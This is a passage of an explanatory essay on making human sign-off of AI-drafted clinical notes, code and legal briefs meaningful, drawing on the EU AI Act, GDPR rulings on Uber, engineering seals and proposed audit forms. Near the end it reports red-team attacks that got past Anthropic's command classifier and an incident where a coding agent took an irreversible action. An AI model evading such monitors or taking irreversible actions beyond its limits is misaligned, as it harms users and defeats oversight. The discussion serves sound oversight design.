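*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, July 2026), a proposal for software security, combines many of these ideas. It lists seven conditions for effective human review, with indicators for each.

| Condition | Indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate for planted faults when working unaided | Shows what a reviewer can do, which may be more than she does on a busy day |
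| Time | Median review time against the time available, and the length of the queue | The median can hide many very fast approvals |
| Information | Missing fields in decision records | A reviewer may not read a complete record |
| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions where the reviewer recorded a view before seeing the AI's, and how often they disagreed | She can enter a token judgement |
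| Vigilance | Catch rate for planted faults over time, and override rate against the AI's error rate | Leaves out false alarms |
| Independence | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest | An independent reviewer may still not read the draft |
| Power to halt | Time taken to stop the system in drills | She can't stop a problem she hasn't noticed |

The competence and vigilance indicators are the most useful because they count the errors reviewers catch. The others mostly show whether a reviewer could check. The doctor with 200 notes would do well on median review time, since she kept 120 of them open for at least 90 seconds, yet she could have read at most 72% of the text. The share of approvals made in less than a minimum reading time would be a better indicator.

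Ghanem recommends including flawless items when measuring how independent two reviewers are, but the table for human review has no false-alarm rate. This omission matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. The table also sets no sample sizes or passing scores, so an organisation could call 12 catches out of 20 either a success or a failure.

Ghanem also writes, too strongly, that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". If 0.5% of drafts are flawed, there is a 61% chance that a batch of 100 contains no flawed drafts, and a perfect reviewer would then have nothing to override. A reviewer would have to go through about 600 drafts without an override before that became strong evidence that she wasn't checking them.

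The proposal's best idea for testing sign-off is a ratio that Ghanem uses to find shared blind spots. It divides the share of the AI's own errors a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors she misses. If the ratio is well above 1, the planted errors are too easy and the test overstates how well she catches the AI's errors. In the hospital example, doctors missed six of the AI's 14 errors (43%) and eight of the 20 planted ones (40%), so the ratio is 1.07. With so few errors, though, the true ratio could be from about 0.5 to 2.4.

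Ghanem reports no new experiment and warns that an adversary who learns the planted faults can prepare for them. Signers can do the same if they tell each other which errors were planted, so an organisation has to keep its planted errors secret and replace them regularly.

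## Designing a sign-off that others can rely on

A hospital that has measured its doctors' catch rates still has to decide what doctors should be promising when they sign. Several fields already have laws and professional rules meant to distinguish real review from a formality. None is enough alone, but together they contain most of what a workable design needs.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

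The EU's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Its Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
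- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

If a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

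Nearly all of this concerns what an overseer could do. A bored reviewer with a stop button and a warning about automation bias might catch almost nothing, and the system could still meet most of the list. The word "effectively" may demand more, but the article sets no catch rate. It also deals mainly with how companies build their systems, while the employer that uses the system decides how many cases each reviewer gets. (A separate article makes the employer choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.)

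Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed it. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They don't include coding agents or the tools lawyers use to draft briefs, and an AI scribe would probably fall under the article only if it counted as a medical device.

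### "Meaningful" involvement and the Uber rulings

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An employer can't avoid this restriction by having an employee click "confirm", because a decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

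That boundary was at issue in a Dutch case about Uber, which had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its software had made only the first finding, and that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision under internal rules that required them to consider other facts too. In April 2023 the court still held that three of the four deactivations were solely automated, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those three drivers. An account in the AI Incident Database quotes the court's view that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

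Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating his account, and the court found that this made real human intervention plausible enough. A reviewer who has only the software's data has little basis for disagreeing with its output. An interview can bring out facts that the software doesn't have, though it doesn't prove that the reviewer had an open mind.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked Uber for evidence that its reviewers had made a difference, and found that having two reviewers and a written procedure was not enough. It did not try to estimate how many wrong deactivations the risk team would have caught. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling and imposed a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

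In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824.99 million, on Uber for deactivations in which it found no human intervention, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case. Uber called the fine disproportionate, said its policies include human reviews and announced an appeal, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

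The UK has loosened its version of the rule. Since 5 February 2026 it has allowed most automated decisions as long as organisations provide safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The law still has to say which decisions count as automated, and it now does so by asking whether there was "meaningful human involvement". Under the regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

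- review the decision at a point where the review can change the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take the relevant data into account

The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the person was involved. The consultation's closing date was 29 May (ICO, 2026), and in mid-November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final guidance as forthcoming. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the idea of human involvement inconsistently, which gives the regulator reason to want clearer rules.

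The UK criteria come closer to requiring scrutiny than Article 14 does, because the reviewer must use the data, but they include no test of whether the reviewer would have noticed a wrong decision.

### Seals, tags and certificates

In the US, plans for a bridge or a large building usually need the seal of a licensed engineer who was in "responsible charge" of the work. California defines responsible charge as independent control and direction of the work, using the engineer's own skill and judgement. Its regulations also require the engineer to be able to answer questions from equally qualified engineers in enough detail to leave little doubt that he knew the work. State licensing laws make it an offence to seal plans that one neither prepared nor supervised, and in Florida an engineer can lose his licence for it.

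New York has an exception that would suit AI drafts. An engineer may seal documents that somebody else prepared, but must write a thorough evaluation of them, including the design calculations, and keep it for at least six years.

The developer who shipped code in a language he barely knew would fail California's test. A company could use the same test by picking one piece of approved work a month and asking the signer to explain it to a colleague. A good explanation wouldn't prove that the signer had looked for errors, but a signer who can't explain the work at all probably couldn't have caught them.

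The Linux kernel bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line because, under its policy, only a human can legally certify the right to contribute code. The policy also asks contributors to use a separate "Assisted-by" line to name the AI tool and model version that helped write the change.

In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to file a certificate about their use of AI when they first appeared in a case. They had to attest either that AI would draft no part of their filings or that a person would check any AI-written language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Lawyers filed the certificate before writing their briefs, so they were only promising to check, and it could not serve as evidence that they had. The federal appeals court for the region proposed requiring a certificate for each brief, but dropped the idea in 2024 after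 many lawyers objected.

Florida's supreme court adopted a narrower rule in late May 2026. Filings in the state's courts must now include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The verification covers the finished document, and anyone can check both claims afterwards. It is less clear whether a real case that doesn't support the argument counts as "accurately cited".

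### Putting the parts together

A useful sign-off states what the signer checked, what they checked it against and what they left out. A statement such as "I have reviewed this note" is nearly impossible to prove false, because it could mean anything from a glance to an hour's work. But if the signer writes "I compared every dose with today's orders", an auditor can make the same comparison, and a mismatch means that the statement was false or the check was poor.

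The signer also has to be able to do the task without the AI, as the engineer in responsible charge must, but ability isn't enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Sterz and colleagues that overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over themselves (they aren't exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. An expert who has already signed 90 notes that day may be too exhausted and unmotivated to check the next one properly.

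The signer needs to see the source itself, such as the recording, test result or court opinion, rather than the AI's explanation of it. The record should also show who or what drafted each part, including text that the software copied from an older document. If an AI agent wrote both the draft and the review, the record has to show that too, or readers will mistake the review for a second person's opinion.

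There should be a limit on how much one person is asked to sign off in a given time, because nobody can read a 600-word note in nine seconds, however the form is designed. The limit only works if the signer can refuse without much trouble. For example, the firm would have to set an internal deadline well before the court's to give a local lawyer a real choice.

Finally, someone has to audit a sample of what the signer approved, and the organisation has to share the consequences when an error gets through. The organisation chooses the tool, sets the number of drafts and decides how much time to allow, while the signer mostly decides only whether to check. If she takes all the blame for errors, her employer can raise the workload without facing any consequences itself. In *Johnson v. Dunn* the law firm escaped sanctions partly because it had an AI policy. That may have been fair on the facts,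 but courts could ask more of firms in future, such as proof that they had tested whether lawyers followed the policy.

### A form for AI-drafted clinic notes

Take the clinic from the earlier calculations, with its better model. Its five doctors each sign 200 AI-drafted notes a month, and 1% of the drafts contain a serious error. (The clinic's numbers are all invented.) Each note could come with this form:

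| Part of the form | Example entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draft opens | Amoxicillin 500 mg, allergic to latex, chest X-ray this week | Doctor |
| Who drafted what | Scribe, version 4.1, wrote everything except the examination. Past history copied from the March note. | Software |
| Checked | I compared the medicines, doses, allergies, diagnosis and plan with my list and today's orders. | Doctor |
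| Not checked | Family history, copied past history | Set by the clinic |
| Evidence | Links to the recording, with saved copies of the draft and the list | Software |
| Decision | Signed after one correction | Doctor |
| Workload | Ninth note today, with three minutes of checking time left | Software |

The first row matters most. The doctor writes her list before she opens the draft, so the software can highlight anything on the list that the draft leaves out, such as an allergy. It can't catch anything missing from both, and nobody seems to have tested this method on clinical notes.

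The next doctor sees the "checked" and "not checked" entries at the top of the note. If the family history matters to her decision, she knows to ask the patient again.

The clinic should extend the check only if doing so prevents a loss greater than the time it takes. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a serious error, and each missed error leads to a total loss of 2,000 minutes. The doctor needs 90 seconds to write the list and check the items on the form, and this finds 55% of serious errors. Another 90 seconds on the rest of the note would raise this to 60%. The first 90 seconds prevent an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.55 × 2,000 = 11 minutes per draft. The next 90 seconds would prevent only one minute, which is less than the time they take, so the clinic is right to leave out the rest of the note. If serious errors rose above 1.5% of drafts, the clinic should include it again.

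The doctor bears only 200 of the 2,000 minutes, so even the short check is worth 1.1 minutes to her, less than the 1.5 it takes. The clinic therefore has to set aside time for checking. Each doctor signs about ten notes a working day, so she needs 15 minutes. If the clinic books 15 patients instead of ten, it has to provide 22 or 23 minutes. Any drafts left when the time runs out are labeled "unchecked AI draft" and wait until the next day. She can also discard a poor draft and dictate her own note, and the clinic doesn't count the extra time against her.

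The clinic's audit plan has four parts:

| Audit | How much | What it shows | What the clinic does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in the parts doctors say they check | 32 a month | Whether the group's catch rate is falling | Allows more time or fewer notes if it drops |
| Random visits, with draft and signed note compared with the recording | 50 a month | The scribe's error rate, the errors that got through, and sound text that doctors wrongly changed | Corrects the notes, tells affected patients and reviews what the form covers |
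| Signing times | Every note | Approvals too fast for the check described | Rechecks those notes and asks the doctor why |
| A colleague's questions about one signed note | One per doctor a month | Whether the doctor knew what she signed | Reviews training and workload |

The 96 planted errors per quarter are enough to detect a fall of about 20 percentage points in the group's average. Each doctor sees only about 19 of them, too few to justify disciplining anyone. When a serious error harms a patient, the investigators look at the doctor's statement and at how many notes the clinic gave her that day. If she had the promised time and falsely claimed to have checked the dose, she is held responsible. The clinic is liable if it had cut the time or if the error was in a part of the note that the form didn't cover.

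Recording signing times also makes it harder for a doctor to use the form to avoid blame, because her claim to have checked five items is hard to believe when the record shows she had the note open for six seconds.

### What changes for code

Software engineers can test a draft by running it, which doctors can't do. Test results can therefore provide much of the evidence attached to a code change, and the person signing off can focus their statement on what the tests don't cover. They might write, "I read the permission checks and the database change. I did not read the page layout." The approval has to apply to one exact version of the code and lapse if an agent changes anything afterwards. It should also state any conditions, which GitHub's records at Manji's startup left out.

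The developer who gave the agent its instructions signs as the author, and somebody else signs as the reviewer. For code that controls logins, encryption or permissions, Ghanem wants the reviewer to form a view before reading the AI's reasons for writing it that way. A second AI can also review the code, but coming from a different vendor is weak evidence that it will notice different mistakes, because vendors train on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites an analysis in which nine models made broadly the same coding errors.

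Faulty software changes are often easy to reverse, so a company that can undo them quickly can accept less checking before release. A doctor can also correct a mistaken note, but can't undo an injection that a colleague has already given because of it.

### What changes for briefs

A brief contains separate claims about cases, so the form can have one row per citation. Each row gives the sentence in the brief, the passage of the opinion that supports it and the name of the person who read that passage. If Rollo's team had filled in a row for each citation, they would have found that a real case they cited was about something else.

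The evidence has to be the court opinion itself, not an AI tool's description of it. Leading AI legal research tools look up sources before answering, but they still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that UNC Law Library cites.

Even finding a case in a legal database is weaker evidence than it seems. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of ChatGPT's invented opinions to his order as an example of what not to cite. Both of the main US legal databases initially added its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited, and removed the text within days. A lawyer who searched for the case before then might have found it, and would have had to read the surrounding warnings to learn that it was fake.

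Lawyers can't limit their responsibility as the clinic's form does, since the signature on a federal filing covers the whole argument. The table of citations would be evidence supporting that signature, but it could still help lawyers be honest about who did which part of the work. A local lawyer could state that the out-of-state lawyer checked the citations and that he himself read only the argument. The judge could then decide whether that was acceptable before relying on the brief.

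### The time the tool was meant to save

The tool's main attraction is that it saves time, but checking uses up some of that time. Suppose the clinic's scribe saves five minutes of writing per note before anyone checks the draft, or 83 hours a month. The doctors' checks take 25 of those hours. If an auditor needs 20 minutes for each of the 50 visits, the audit takes another 17. Planting errors takes some time too, which leaves the clinic with about half the saving.

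In return, the doctors stop five or six serious errors a month, which would have done about 180 hours' worth of harm. A clinic that counts all 83 hours as savings is gaining some of that time by exposing its patients to more harm.

The objection would hold if fewer than about 0.14% of drafts contained a serious error, because the short check would then no longer be worthwhile for everyone taken together. Showing that the scribe is that accurate would require an audit of about 2,200 drafts that found no serious errors. At 50 visits a month, this would take the clinic nearly four years, but ten similar clinics with the same scribe could pool their audits and finish in under five months. Doctors could then stop checking drafts, and the form would show that they no longer do.

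Checking everything may also be a poor use of limited time. Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer to which the AI tended to give undeserved points. The study recorded how people felt but not how many grading errors they caught, so it supports narrower checks only as a way to keep reviewers motivated.

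### Disclaiming the rest

A narrow statement can also let the signer avoid responsibility. A doctor could check only the patient's name and the date, then declare everything else unchecked. The clinic's form prevents this because the clinic chooses in advance what the form covers. The clinic also pays for errors in whatever the form leaves out, so leaving out the doses would be expensive.

A colleague in a hurry may also ignore the disclaimer and treat a report marked "dictated but not read" like any other. Software could do a little more than a stamp by showing unchecked text in grey and preventing users from copying it into the next note, so that a false family history doesn't gain credibility through repetition. We don't know whether readers would pay attention to the grey text.

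Some careful doctors would also read less than they do now, because the form wouldn't make them responsible for checking the family history. In the example, full reading would take 25 more hours of work each month and catch one more error every two months. The clinic can defend not requiring it, but should expect to have to do so to a patient one day. Many signers already skip the same parts, though their signatures imply that they read them.

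### Approvals that should go

Some human approvals catch so little that adding a form to them isn't worthwhile. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the automated classifier blocked 89%. A company that can have only one of these checks should choose the classifier. Ghanem reports that AI systems also found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities in the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, under rules that banned human involvement.

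Anthropic kept some limits when it removed the prompts. It designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. If the program can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, attack the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some attacks secret for the second test, so Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them.

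Ghanem proposes a way to decide which approvals to keep. It depends on how much harm a wrong action would do, whether someone can undo it, how fast the decision has to be, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the inputs. Ghanem gives reversibility the most weight. For software security, the results include:

| Action | Most independence Ghanem would allow the AI |
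|---|---|
| Sorting and ranking security alerts | Acts alone |
| Writing code with no security-sensitive part, with fixed tests, a different AI as reviewer and an easy way to undo the change | Acts within set limits, and people audit a sample |
| Changing login, encryption or permission code | A person approves each change |
| Changing what the software is supposed to do | A person decides |

Ghanem also argues that when there are very many actions, approving each one catches fewer errors than setting well-chosen limits on the system and auditing a sample. The limits and automated checks have to stop the errors, because someone who audits 5% of actions at random will find at most 5% of the errors, which is worse than Anthropic's testers did, and will find them only after the damage. The audit is useful for measuring how often the limits and checks fail. This approach is a good replacement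 for approval only when people can undo the damage.

Someone still has to answer for the system. Ghanem calls this person the accountable owner, who sets the limits, accepts the remaining risk and is independent of the team that builds or runs the models. The owner could also become a rubber stamp, but she makes a few decisions a year instead of a hundred a day and has audit results to base them on. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a stricter proposal by Green for public bodies, which would have to justify and evaluate an AI system and submit it to democratic review.

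For decisions about people, the law limits how far an organisation can replace individual review with audits. Under the UK's draft guidance, a system with no individual review still makes solely automated decisions, even if it is well audited and the audits prevent more mistakes than a tired reviewer would. A UK employer could admit that its decisions are automated and provide the safeguards the law then requires. That may serve people better than a reviewer who changes nothing, provided they can get someone to listen when they object. In the EU, where Article 22 is stricter, relying on solely automated decisions would often be illegal.

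Replacing people with automated checks also assumes that someone can specify what to check. Relins and Birks doubt that this is possible for much of what general-purpose AI writes for the police, and they don't think human review solves the problem either. They recommend pausing the operational use of such AI in policing until there is adequate evidence on when it is safe.

### Keeping a person on irreversible actions

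The case for keeping human approval is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. An audit can't restore a deleted database, and Anthropic's classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The person might also do better on the remaining prompts, because she would have time to read them and more reason to. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands. Ten of them can't be undone, and the only two dangerous commands are among those ten. If the user has to approve every command, one prompt in 500 is dangerous. If she has to approve only the ten, one in five is.

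That prediction comes from theory, and there is little evidence for it. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, though they had nothing at stake and saw mostly routine prompts. A company that keeps approval for irreversible actions should insert a few fake dangerous requests and measure how many its engineers catch.

If reviewers catch few problems, it is better to change the action than to keep asking for approval. A company can back up the database before any deletion, or delay the deletion by a day so that someone can cancel it. Ghanem describes a coding platform where an agent took an action it could not reverse, and the operators recovered from a stored snapshot. The platform then separated test data from live data, improved its ability to undo changes, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Ghanem argues that an AI shouldn't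 be able to take an action if nobody can make it reversible and it can't wait for a careful review.
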